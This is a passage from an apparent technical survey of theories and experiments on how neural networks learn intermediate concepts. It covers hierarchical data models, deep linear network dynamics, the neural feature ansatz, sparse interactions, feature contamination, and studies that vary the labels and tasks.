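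They also found that networks became insensitive to shifts and to synonyms at the same training-set size, which was also where test error fell. As with synonyms, a shifted pattern has the same parent symbol as the original and hence the same correlation with the class, so the network groups the two together. This could explain why image classifiers that are less sensitive to small deformations tend to make fewer errors on CIFAR-10.

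In the thesis *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, which includes the work on the hierarchy model, Petrini (2023) finds that shallow fully connected networks can learn to ignore irrelevant linear directions but do poorly with smooth deformations. When the data has smooth deformations, a kernel method that learns no features may be the better choice.

### Sentences and next-token prediction

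In the original model, every symbol expands into the same number of parts, so the boundaries between parts are always in the same positions. In sentences, the boundaries vary, so a reader may take "the complex houses" for a noun phrase and discover later that "houses" is the verb.

In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) allow each symbol to expand into two or three parts. The same three symbols can then be one group, or a pair followed by the start of another group. Their algorithm measures how strongly each adjacent pair correlates with the class, keeps the strongly correlated pairs and clusters them into synonyms. It does the same for triples after subtracting the correlations due only to pairs inside them. Then it replaces the groups with their parent symbols and repeats the procedure one level up.

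Parley and colleagues prove that this algorithm recovers the rules when the vocabulary is very large and the correlations are exact, and they calculate how many examples are needed to estimate the correlations. The claim that networks need the same number is a conjecture, supported by tests in which the learning curves of convolutional networks and a transformer lined up once the researchers rescaled the training-set size by the predicted amount. For hierarchies with three levels, a network designed around the two possible group sizes still needed far fewer examples than the transformer, though the number grew with the vocabulary in the same way for both. Parley and colleagues acknowledge that they analyze an algorithm and not gradient descent, so agreement on the number of examples does not prove that the networks group symbols as the algorithm does.

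In language modeling, the next token can take the place of the class label. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), Cagnetta and Wyart showed in 2024 that a limited training set acts like a limited context window, because correlations between distant tokens are too weak to detect. More data reveal correlations over longer distances, which makes higher-level latent variables learnable. The levels therefore become learnable one after another, from the bottom up, whereas in classification they all become learnable at about the same training-set size.

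In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the hierarchy to explain where high-level variables appear in a language model. When the tree is fixed, belief propagation can compute the exact probability of every hidden symbol (*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, 2025). To predict the next token, it works up from the observed tokens to increasingly abstract symbols, then back down to the possible next tokens. If a network's layers carried out these steps in order, the most abstract variables would appear in the middle layers.

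Doshi and colleagues tested this with two artificial languages that share their upper rules but differ in their lower rules and words. A translation pair has the same upper symbols, so the representations of the two sentences should be most similar in the middle layers. Transformers with 8 layers showed this pattern, and so did the language model OLMo-3-7B on English and Polish. This agrees with earlier evidence that semantic content is greatest in the middle of language models. A classifier needs only the upward half of the computation, which would explain why its semantic content is greatest near the output.

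However, a peak in the middle is a loose pattern that other accounts might also predict. Doshi and colleagues chose the rate at which their theoretical network forgets used information partly because that value matched the trained transformers better. They also focused on training data with a certain share of mixed-language sentences, because with other shares the transformers sometimes followed a shorter algorithm without the gradual downward half. A new prediction is more convincing. If the middle layers add abstract information step by step, then removing from each layer whatever a linear function can predict from the previous layer should make translated sentences look more similar. They confirmed this in pretrained language models.

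### Do natural images and text have this structure?

For the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per symbol. The formula gives a sample complexity of 1,250 to 33,750 images, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs, and the range is so wide that a match was almost certain. A direct test would check whether networks ignore synonyms in real images. Tomasini and Wyart say no method for this exists yet, and suggest using image generators that can change the low-level features of a picture.

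Several assumptions are plainly false for photographs. A low-level pattern can have more than one possible parent, since a dark disk can be a wheel, a pupil or a button. Parts also do not vary independently. A car's wheels usually match, but in the hierarchy model each wheel would get its own style at random. The proof by Ren and colleagues uses this kind of independence to keep the training signal clean.

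Real features also differ in frequency. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies data in which the rules at one level follow Zipf's law, so a few are very common and most are rare. In classification, the common rules can be learned from far less data than the rare ones, so the error falls gradually as the training set grows, rather than dropping at one characteristic size. In next-token prediction, the hierarchy still determines how fast the error falls.

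AlexNet's small number of part units also fits the theory poorly, since parts should come between simple features and objects. But this is not decisive evidence against the theory, which describes whole layers rather than individual units. Rotating a layer leaves its synonymic sensitivity unchanged, so a network could be insensitive to all synonyms even if no unit represented a single latent variable.

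### Whether the recovered variables are semantic

Doshi and colleagues interpret the upper symbols of their languages as semantic content. This is reasonable in one respect, because a representation that stays the same when the wording changes is closer to a meaning than to a form. Low synonymic sensitivity is also stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the layer has discarded the differences between synonyms. Since the later layers receive only what passes through that layer, a network that still classifies correctly must be using what remains.

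But the symbols are defined only by their place in the rules. The researchers drew those rules at random, and a network can at best recover the symbols up to a change of names. Whether a recovered variable matches what a person would call an airplane depends on whether the latent variables behind real photographs are the ones people have words for. The theorems assume the latent variables, so they cannot establish whether this is true.

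They also don't favor meaningful variables over accidental ones. In the earlier example of huskies photographed in snow, the snow might look powdery, icy or trampled. All three textures would have the same correlation with "husky", so a network would group them just as it groups different shapes of snout. It would then have an abstract variable for snow that ignores its texture, but would still misclassify a husky on a lawn.

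## Theorems about training dynamics and trained functions

The theorems about nested data assume that the data have built-in latent variables and show that a network can find them. Other theories start from the equations of gradient descent, or from the function that a network computes after training, and derive results about its hidden layers. Most predict only that the representation will change in some way. A few predict which variable will appear, and one also predicts the layer and the amount of data needed.

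### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinearity, so it can compute only linear functions, all of which a single layer could also compute. Training it is more complicated than training a single layer, because each layer's update depends on the current weights of the others. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives an exact formula for the training of such a network with two layers of weights.

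Their network learns facts about living things. The input names an item, and the network has to output its properties. Take the four items that Saxe and colleagues use and seven properties:

| Item | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
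| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A singular value decomposition splits this table into modes. Each mode links a contrast between items to the properties that vary with it. Its strength s is its singular value. The network's output is a sum of the same modes, each with a strength a that starts close to zero and ends at s.

In the two-layer network, a mode passes through one weight in each layer. If the two weights are equal, each is √a. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error, s − a, so the strength of the mode follows

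τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the unit of time. While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, so strong modes take off first. If a mode starts at a small strength ε, learning it takes a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). In a network with a single layer, the equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and all modes reach half their strength at the same time.

The table of animals and plants has four modes. With a starting strength of 0.001, they reach half their final strength at these times, in units of τ:

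| Mode | Strength s | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

The two-layer network therefore first treats everything as a generic living thing, then separates animals from plants, and finally separates the individual items. During training, it temporarily gives some weight to the prediction that a salmon flies, although no example taught it this. The first two modes each add 0.25 to this prediction, and the third subtracts 0.5. Because the network learns the third mode later, the prediction rises to about 0.38 before it falls to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors with those of children who believe that worms have bones.

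They show that broad distinctions have the larger singular values when properties spread down a family tree and occasionally change along a branch. But if the categories at a middle level are unusually different from each other, that level can have the strongest modes, and the network then learns it first. So the order of learning depends on the strength of the correlations, and breadth matters only because broad categories usually have strong ones.

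The theory also predicts which categories a network will learn at all. Suppose K_o items tend to share K_f properties, among N_o items and N_f properties in total. The network learns this category only if its coherence,

C = SNR × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f),

is above 1. The signal-to-noise ratio SNR measures how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a ratio of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 such items has a coherence of 0.95 and remains invisible. Dogs form a coherent category in this sense, while things that are red and cannot swim do not.

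This result predicts which concepts the network forms as well as how it changes. The network represents animals and plants along an axis of its hidden layer, although "animal" is not one of the outputs. In the small table, "moves" happens to pick out the same items as "animal", but in the larger example no single property needs to define a category. The result supports both the data-structure and task-demand explanations, because the modes come from correlations between the items and the properties that the network must predict. If the outputs recorded only the items' colors, the modes would be different. Depth determines the order of learning, but the one-layer network ends up with the same function.

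The hidden layer can rotate freely, as in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, so the theory does not predict what single units represent. It predicts the similarities between items only if training starts from small weights. When Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from large random weights, the networks learned the same function but organized the items differently.

A linear network cannot do most of what a scene classifier does. The network takes the item itself as input, so something else must already have recognized the canary. A linear network could not recognize it from pixels, nor could it compute a product such as x₁x₂ in the staircase function. Its layers all carry the same modes, so it cannot build a wheel from edges and then a car from wheels. Saxe and colleagues mention that some parts of meaning need nonlinear processing, including context, causal structure and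 the roles things play in events.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, extend this kind of theory to many layers, but only for the first step of gradient descent. They consider very wide networks whose weights are scaled so that features can change. Let K(x, x′) be the similarity of two inputs before training. After one step, their similarity in layer ℓ is

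K(x, x′) + c × ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6 × g(x)g(x′), with g(x) = Σ K(x, x_j) y_j.

The sum runs over the training examples, y_j is the correct output for example j, and c depends on the step size. Two inputs become more similar if both resemble examples with high outputs or both resemble examples with low outputs. The factor that contains ℓ is 1 in the first layer and 30 in the fourth, so deeper layers change much more.

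However, g is already a rough guess at the output, so the new direction is not an intermediate variable. When Bhandarkar and Hanin fit a predictor to the new features by ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), its predictions are the old ones multiplied by a constant of at least 1, so a classifier that used only the sign of the score would make the same decisions. The larger predictions can reduce the error in regression, but only if the inputs vary especially strongly along a direction that also predicts the output. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the new representation does not help, because no setting beats the best predictor based on the original features.

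### The neural feature ansatz

An ansatz is a guess about the form of an answer. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, guessed that each layer of a trained network gives large weights to whatever affects the output most. For the first layer, the formula in its more recent form is

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ ((1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ)^α.

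The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) lists how much the output on example i would change if each input changed slightly. The average on the right is called the average gradient outer product. For images, each of its diagonal entries is the average squared sensitivity of the output to one pixel, and the other entries show which pixels affect the output together. On the left, each diagonal entry of W₁ᵀW₁ is the total squared weight on one pixel. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) describes the right-hand side as amplifying inputs that affect the output and de-emphasizing those that don't.

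The 2022 preprint has no exponent, which amounts to α = 1, while the version published in 2024 proposes 1/2. The theory of deep linear networks explains where an exponent comes from. In the network of Saxe and colleagues, each of the two layers contributes √a to a mode. The squared first-layer weight is then a, and the squared sensitivity of the output is a², so the exponent is 1/2. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that the exponent is 1/L in a linear network with L layers. The proof requires adjacent layers to start balanced, which roughly means that they carry each mode with equal strength. If they start unbalanced, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, balances them over time.

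For nonlinear networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks to detect a necktie, a smile, rosy cheeks or beard stubble in photographs of faces. In the first layer, the two sides of the formula had correlations of 0.970 to 0.998. On 121 classification tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85, though the researchers started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights to make the comparison clearer. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) adds that the match is usually close but not perfect, and depends on the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure.

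It can also fail in a very small network. Tansley and colleagues consider a function that adds up the positive parts of two inputs, so that f(1, −2) = 1. A network with two ReLU units, one for each input, computes it exactly, and W₁ᵀW₁ is the identity matrix. But both inputs affect the output in a quarter of cases, so the average gradient outer product has nonzero entries off the diagonal, and no power of it is proportional to the identity.

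*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) proves an alternative for networks trained with weight decay. When training has converged, the pull of weight decay on each weight exactly cancels the push from the training examples, which gives an equation for W₁ᵀW₁ in terms of the layer's inputs and their effect on the loss. But every converged network satisfies this equation, so the theorem does not predict which of the possible solutions training will reach.

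Some of the inputs that these networks select correspond to things people have words for. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect glasses, its largest first-layer weights were on the pixels where glasses appear. A second network with a frozen first layer fit the training data equally well but had a higher test error. However, glasses were the label in this experiment, not a mid-level concept.

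Other networks relied on accidental features of the data. The researchers put a small star in the corner of each picture, one color for trucks and another for airplanes, and the network used only the star. A network that detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy relied mostly on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered its accuracy by 3.7%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2%. Perhaps people who wear lipstick often wear eye makeup too. The formula fit such cases well because it measures a feature's influence on the output, whether that feature is a concept or a shortcut.

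The formula also gives no information about single units, because if a rotation Q mixes the first layer's units, (QW₁)ᵀ(QW₁) is still W₁ᵀW₁. The gradients on the right-hand side come from the trained network, so the formula connects a layer's weights to a function that training has already found.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues turned it into a learning procedure that fits a kernel predictor, reweights the inputs according to the predictor's average gradient outer product, and repeats. The resulting models, called Recursive Feature Machines, performed very well on tabular data. They have no hidden layers in which a concept could form, so this kind of feature learning can improve predictions without producing mid-level concepts.

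### Predicting which units specialize

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, try to predict which features a network will learn before it is trained. They calculate the probability that a network with random weights already computes something close to the correct answer. The number of examples needed for learning is at least roughly proportional to the negative logarithm of that probability. This logarithm resembles the ln(1/P(h)) term in the generalization bound for unequally weighted classifiers, but here it sets an approximate minimum on the number of examples.

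Rubin and colleagues consider random networks that happen to compute the right answer. They compare a few internal arrangements that would make this possible and predict that the least improbable one will form. In one example, the network has two hidden layers of N₁ and N₂ units, and the correct output is proportional to z³ − 3z, where z is a fixed weighted sum of d inputs. The training data contain the inputs and the output but not z, so z is a simple intermediate variable.

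The table compares the requirements of three arrangements for d = 100 and N₂ = 10,000. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Arrangement | Cost | With N₁ = 100 | With N₁ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hidden layer learns features | d³ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A few units in the second layer represent z | √(N₂d) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A few units in the first layer represent z, and all units in the second weakly represent the output | (N₁N₂d)^(1/3) | 464 | 2,154 |

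The second formula comes from minimizing the sum of two terms. Making M units represent z contributes Md, and producing the correct output from those units contributes N₂/M, which shrinks as M grows. The sum is smallest at M = √(N₂/d), which is 10 of the 10,000 units.

The theory therefore predicts that, for the same data and task, z will appear in the first layer if that layer is narrow and in the second layer if the first is wide. In experiments, as N₁ increased, the number of first-layer units that represented z initially grew at the predicted rate, and then second-layer units took over. This result clearly supports the architecture explanation. It also shows that the depth at which a concept appears need not reflect its complexity.

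The theory from Rubin and colleagues cannot yet predict an airplane detector. They choose the candidate arrangements by hand, so they can't predict an arrangement they haven't thought of. They call their rules for how features pass from layer to layer heuristic principles. The theory describes networks after very long training with added noise, and it does not yet cover superposition. It also needs a formula for the correct output, which nobody has for photographs of airfields.

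Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, also uses Bayesian probabilities and suggests why learning might happen in stages. Consider a region of similar weight settings with average loss L on n examples. The negative logarithm of the region's probability, given the data, is roughly

nL + λ ln n.

The learning coefficient λ measures how few of the region's settings do nearly as well as its best ones. It is half the number of parameters in an ordinary statistical model but can be much lower in a neural network, where many changes to the weights leave the output unchanged.

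Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and a refined one has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 50. The crude solution is more probable up to about 48,500 examples, and the refined one is more probable after that. As the amount of data grows, learning would then look like a series of jumps to more accurate but more complicated solutions. Treating these jumps as stages of gradient descent requires assuming that training time acts in a similar way to the amount of data. λ is also a single number for each region, so a higher value can show that the network's solution has become more complicated, but not whether it now includes an airplane detector or a concrete detector.

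### Sparse interactions between inputs

A research programme led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University approaches concepts through the trained function alone. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, who are not the team that proved the result on layer-by-layer training, divide an input into n variables, such as image regions or words. They then mask some of the variables and record the output. Let u(T) be the output when only the variables in T are visible, minus the output when everything is masked. The interaction of a set S is

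I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) u(T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of variables in the sets.

For example, suppose a wheel alone raises the score for "car" by 1, a windshield alone raises it by 0.5, and both together raise it by 4. Their interaction is 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5. This is the part of the score that requires both, so an interaction works like a logical AND. The interactions within any visible set add up to the output for that set. This follows from algebra for any function, so it isn't specific to neural networks. The empirical claim is that most interactions are close to zero.

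Ren and colleagues prove that few interactions can be salient, meaning clearly different from zero, under three conditions:

- Interactions among more than M variables have no effect.
- On average, the output rises as more variables become visible.
- The output does not fall too steeply when variables disappear. With m′ of m variables left, the average output must be at least (m′/m)^p of what it was, for some constant p. If p is 1, for instance, hiding half of the variables may cost at most half of the output.

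The number of salient interactions among k variables then grows at most in proportion to n^p, with a small correction to the exponent, while the number of possible interactions grows like n^k. The bound is much weaker if positive and negative interactions largely cancel.

To test the theorem, the researchers chose 10 words from each of 1,000 sentences and computed all 1,024 possible interactions among them in three language models. They counted an interaction as salient if it was at least 5% as strong as the strongest one, and found averages of 29, 51 and 30 salient interactions in the three models. The theorem's upper bounds averaged between 184 and 293, or up to 29% of all possible interactions. They set M to 9, so the first condition excluded only the interaction among all 10 words. The 10% to 15% of sentences that violated the second condition had more salient interactions, 43 to 80 on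 average, but still far fewer than 1,024. So the interactions were sparser than the theorem guarantees, and they were also sparse in sentences where the theorem doesn't apply.

Ren and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes from the task, not the architecture, because a task with partly hidden inputs requires smooth behavior. But their conditions concern the trained network's outputs, and the theorem does not show that training leads to networks that satisfy these conditions.

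A more basic objection is that the theorem does not cover hidden layers. The interactions depend only on the network's outputs, so the rotation test of Bau and colleagues would not have changed any of them. A network with few salient interactions could have a hidden unit for "wheel and windshield", represent it with a combination of units, or compute it separately for each class.

Interactions also don't need to match concepts that people would name. In one example, an interaction between the headlight and the front wheel usually raised a network's score for "motorbike". This interaction is easy to interpret because people had labeled these parts in the data set, and the researchers used each part as one variable. If the variables had been arbitrary patches, someone would have had to find a name for each combination.

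Some simple concepts produce many interactions rather than a sparse set. Suppose a network recognizes sky when at least one of 10 patches is blue. This is an OR, and by the definition above it produces 1,023 interactions, all of the same strength. Ren and colleagues list this case as an exception and suggest treating such an OR as a single concept. But such exceptions may be common, because many mid-level concepts involve alternatives. For example, an airplane detector should respond to a nose, a tail or a wing, whichever is in view.

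The programme's vocabulary has become more cautious. Li and Zhang earlier asked in a title whether a neural network really encodes "symbolic concepts". Ren and colleagues use "interaction primitives" in their title and explain symbolic concepts in their abstract as "more precisely, sparse primitive inference patterns". They explicitly set aside what a concept is in the cognitive sense. The newer term describes the theorem better, because the theorem shows that the output has a short description in terms of inputs. Such a description is neither necessary nor sufficient for a concept in a hidden layer.

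The claimed link to generalization is also tentative. Ren and colleagues regard interactions among very many variables as signs of overfitting, since masking any one of the variables would remove the interaction's effect. Earlier papers from the programme used a related kind of interaction to explain overfitting and robustness. But how to tell interactions that generalize from those that don't is listed as an open problem, and the sparsity theorem does not bound test error.

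### Features that do not help

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that even a two-layer network with weight decay can learn features that don't help it predict. This is a counterexample to the simple efficiency explanation, which says that networks form concepts because they learn what helps them predict and ignore the rest.

In their artificial data, each input is a sum of core features, which determine the label, and background features, which are independent of the label. The two kinds are orthogonal, so the network could easily separate them. A network that ignored the background features would classify perfectly, but a ReLU network trained by gradient descent learns them too.

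This happens because a ReLU unit learns only from examples that activate it. Take a unit that contributes to the answer "airplane". Airplane photographs that activate it pull its weights toward everything in the photograph, including the background, while other photographs that activate it push the weights away. If the background has an average brightness of 0.5 in both classes, its weight changes in proportion to

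0.5 × (share of airplane photographs that activate the unit − share of other photographs that do).

At first the unit is active for about equal shares of the airplanes and the other photographs, and the background's weight hardly changes. The unit becomes selective as it learns the core features. Once it is active for 95% of the airplanes and 5% of the other photographs, the background's weight grows in proportion to 0.45, although the background is useless for the task. In a linear network, every example affects the weight whether or not the unit is active, so the effects of the airplanes and the other photographs cancel out. Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks do not learn the background in this setting. The theory of deep linear networks would therefore not predict this effect.

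During training, the background adds about the same amount to the unit's input in both classes, so it does no harm and the training loss approaches zero. When the background changes sign in the test data, it lowers the unit's input, and the unit may stop responding to the core features as well. The network then makes mistakes although it has learned the right features. Such a unit would look like an airplane detector in a dissection of ordinary photographs, but would fail the test on unfamiliar data.

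The theorem covers only two classes and a network with fixed output weights. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in experiments with other nonlinearities and other variants of gradient descent. They also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images to which they had added red borders unrelated to the classes. Pictures of what its deeper layers responded to clearly differed in color from those for a ResNet trained on the original images.

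In another experiment, they trained new networks to copy the representations of CLIP and similar models directly. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar kinds of images, but on unfamiliar versions of ImageNet they had only about half of the originals' advantage over ordinary networks. Contamination could explain this gap, but so could many other differences between a copy and its original.

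These results weaken the task-demand explanation as a general account of features. A network can represent something that helps none of its outputs, just because that thing was present when a useful unit was active. This would be a by-product of gradient descent and the ReLU, as the training-bias and architecture explanations allow. Such a feature can also influence the output without being useful. The background affects the trained network's output, so the average gradient outer product would include it, even though it has never improved a prediction.

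Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pre-training on diverse data keeps such features but represents them more linearly, in a way that interferes less with the useful ones. If they are right, large pretrained models may contain many variables that were unnecessary for their training task, and a linear probe would find them easily.

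## Experiments that vary the task, the labels or the architecture

If researchers keep the photographs but replace the labels, any systematic change in the hidden layers must come from the labels. Few experiments isolate one factor this well, because a new data set usually has different images as well as different labels, and a deeper network is often also wider and more accurate.

### Random labels

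Because networks can memorize random labels, researchers can look at what a network represents when its task gives it no reason to form concepts.

Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, used 5,640 photographs of textures in 47 categories to train two copies of InceptionV3, a deep convolutional network, one with the true labels and the other with random labels. A third copy kept its random starting weights. They then used linear probes on an intermediate layer to predict simple properties of an image, such as how much of it is cyan. The table gives the mean squared error on 376 examples not used to fit the probes. "Energy" and "correlation" are statistics that describe a texture.

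| Property | Untrained network | Random labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan | 200,000 | 0.032 | 0.070 |
| Orange | 700,000 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Energy | 2,000,000 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Correlation | 800,000 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The network with random labels represented these properties about as well as the one with true labels. But the figures for the untrained network don't show that training was needed. The share of cyan pixels is between 0 and 1, so a probe that always output 0 would have an error of at most 1. An error of 200,000 means the regression failed, and a more stable probe might have detected color in the untrained network too.

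Graziani and colleagues trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits with different shares of the labels randomized, then used probes to predict each digit's area from the network's layers. The probes did best on the first layer, however many labels were random. In deeper layers, they did worse as the share of random labels rose. A digit's area is roughly the sum of its pixel values, so a linear probe could calculate it from the raw image. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the deeper layers discard than of what the first layer learns.

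*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) explains why the first layer learns anything useful from random labels. It proves that the layer's weights align with the principal components of the data, which are the uncorrelated directions along which the inputs vary. For example, two neighboring pixels might each have a brightness variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. Their principal components are then the direction in which both get brighter, with a variance of 1.9, and the direction in which one gets brighter and the other darker, with a variance of 0.1. A filter along the second direction is a simple edge detector.

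The proof uses symmetry, assuming that the inputs are normally distributed around zero and that the starting weights favor no direction. Reversing the data along one principal component then gives an equally likely data set, and random labels don't change this. The trained weights must have the same symmetry, so their components along different principal directions are uncorrelated. The proof doesn't determine how large the weights are along each direction. In experiments, their size along a direction first rose and then fell as the variation in the data along that direction increased.

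Photographs are not normally distributed, but Maennel and colleagues found approximate alignment on CIFAR-10 with both random and true labels. They suggest that the alignment also holds for true labels because a patch of 3 by 3 pixels contains almost no information about the class. The alignment is a property of all the filters together and is not obvious from individual ones.

They also showed that this alignment can speed up later training. A VGG-16 network trained on 20,000 images with random labels learned 25,000 other images faster than a new network did, even when they first scaled its weights back to their original size. To test whether alignment was the reason, they set a smaller network's starting weights using image statistics and no labels. With all three convolutional layers set this way, test accuracy was 40% instead of 31% after 100 training steps, and 56% instead of 53% after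 1,000. These layers worked as well as three layers copied from a network trained on random labels.

The result is good evidence for the data-structure explanation in the early layers, because edge-like filters form even when the labels are meaningless. But in some settings, many units in the later layers became so specialized to the random labels that they stopped responding when the network moved on to new images, and it then learned more slowly than a network trained from scratch. Neither study looked for units that detect objects, so we can't conclude that anything like an airplane detector forms without a meaningful task.

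### Coarse and fine labels

A less drastic change keeps the labels true but makes them more or less specific. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* gives a theorem for this case. In its artificial data, every image of a superclass, such as "dog", contains some patches with a feature common to all dogs and some with a feature of one breed. The features are orthogonal directions of equal strength. Some test images are hard because they lack the common feature and contain distracting patterns.

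A two-layer convolutional network trains on images that contain both kinds of feature. If the labels give only the superclass, its error approaches zero on ordinary test images but stays above a fixed level on hard ones for any practical training time. If the labels give the breed, its error approaches zero on both.

This happens because the shared feature appears much more often. With 100 equally common breeds, a dog's nose might appear in every photograph of a dog, but a particular coat in only one in 100. A network that has to answer "dog" learns the nose first. After that it makes few mistakes, so it has little left to learn from the coats. With breed labels, the network has to learn the coats too, because all the breeds have the same nose.

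The images and their latent variables are the same in both cases, so the data-structure explanation can't account for the difference. Task demand can account for it, but not through sharing across outputs. The network learns the coat because a single output depends on it, whereas a nose that helps identify all 100 breeds serves many outputs.

The experiments are less direct. In them, ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, was trained on ImageNet21k with labels from different levels of the dataset's hierarchy, and then trained further on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet1k.

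| Classes in the first training phase | Final accuracy on ImageNet1k |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% |
| 519 | 77.53% |
| 160 | 75.53% |
| 38 | 72.75% |
| ImageNet1k only | 77.91% |

ImageNet21k has about ten times as many images as ImageNet1k, but the extra images did not help when they were labeled with only 519 classes. However, the finest labels cover many of the same things as the 1,000 target classes, so part of their advantage may come from training the network on some of the final task in advance.

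A second set of experiments used the same training images in both phases. The images came from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, and the final task was to sort them into 11 broad groups. A ResNet34 did best after training on an intermediate number of biological categories. Giving every image its own label led to a very high error, and assigning images to random classes was the worst of the alternatives.

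This is consistent with the findings of Maennel and colleagues, who measured how fast a network learned after training on random labels. In the examples they show, its final accuracy on true labels was lower than a new network's. The granularity experiments measured only accuracy after further training, which can itself change the features, so their results fit the theorem but don't show which features the networks had learned.

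### Scenes, objects and tasks without human labels

Zhou and colleagues used network dissection to count how many different concepts had at least one matching unit in the last convolutional layer of networks trained on different tasks. Networks trained to name scenes had more of these concepts than networks of the same architecture trained to name objects. The task-demand explanation predicts this, since detecting a bed or a lamp helps to identify several kinds of room. But the scene photographs also contain more objects than ImageNet's photographs, which usually center on one, so the images could also explain the difference.

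They also took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's object classes and trained it further on scenes. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept. Among the others, one switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and two switched from dogs to horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures and corrals. In a network trained first on scenes and then on objects, several units became dog detectors.

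The new concept usually looked somewhat like the old one. Of the 117 units that changed concepts in the move to scenes, 47 switched to one with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar color. So the new training changed what the units detect, but the old weights limited what they came to detect. Here too, the images changed along with the labels.

Self-supervised training replaces human labels with answers taken from the data, such as the correct arrangement of shuffled image pieces, the order of frames in a video, or the sound that goes with a picture. Zhou and colleagues dissected 12 networks trained this way, nearly all of them versions of AlexNet. Most had many texture detectors and few object detectors, but the networks trained on sounds and puzzles formed some detectors for objects and parts. Recognizing people and cars helps a network predict sounds.

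A network trained to add color to black-and-white photographs had almost no units that detected colors. Its input contained no color, so its units could not learn to respond to it. The lack of color units is therefore little evidence about the effect of the task, which required the network to produce color. Zhou and colleagues, however, take it as a sign that units represent what the task requires.

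The small number of object units in these networks is better evidence that such units depend on what the task demands than that they require human labels. The kitchen generator formed object units without any labels. To produce a convincing kitchen, a generator has to put whole stoves and cabinets in sensible places, while a network that predicts colors can often rely on textures. Zhou and colleagues also found many object detectors in a network trained to write captions, but captions name objects, so this network had something close to object labels.

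### Many tasks at once

If concepts form because many outputs can use the same variable, adding tasks should make concepts more useful. Suppose a network has to judge from a picture of a berry whether the berry is ripe, sweet, poisonous and worth picking, and each answer depends on color and shape. If the network computes color and shape once, every answer becomes a simple combination of those two variables, and what the network learns about color from one task helps with the others.

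Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, varied only the number of tasks. One network scrambled five latent variables into a representation with about 200 dimensions, in which only about 4% of the units were active for any one input. A second network learned its tasks from this representation. Each task was a yes-or-no question about which side of a random boundary the five latent variables lay on.

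They call a representation abstract if what a simple classifier learns in one part of the latent space also holds in another. In the berry example, they would train a linear classifier to separate red from blue berries of one shape, then test it on berries of another shape. A stricter test uses linear regression to predict the exact value of a latent variable outside the region where the regression was trained. As a control, they ran both tests on the scrambled input. The classifiers and regressions did well in the region where they were trained but much worse outside it, so the second network's abstract structure did not simply come from its input.

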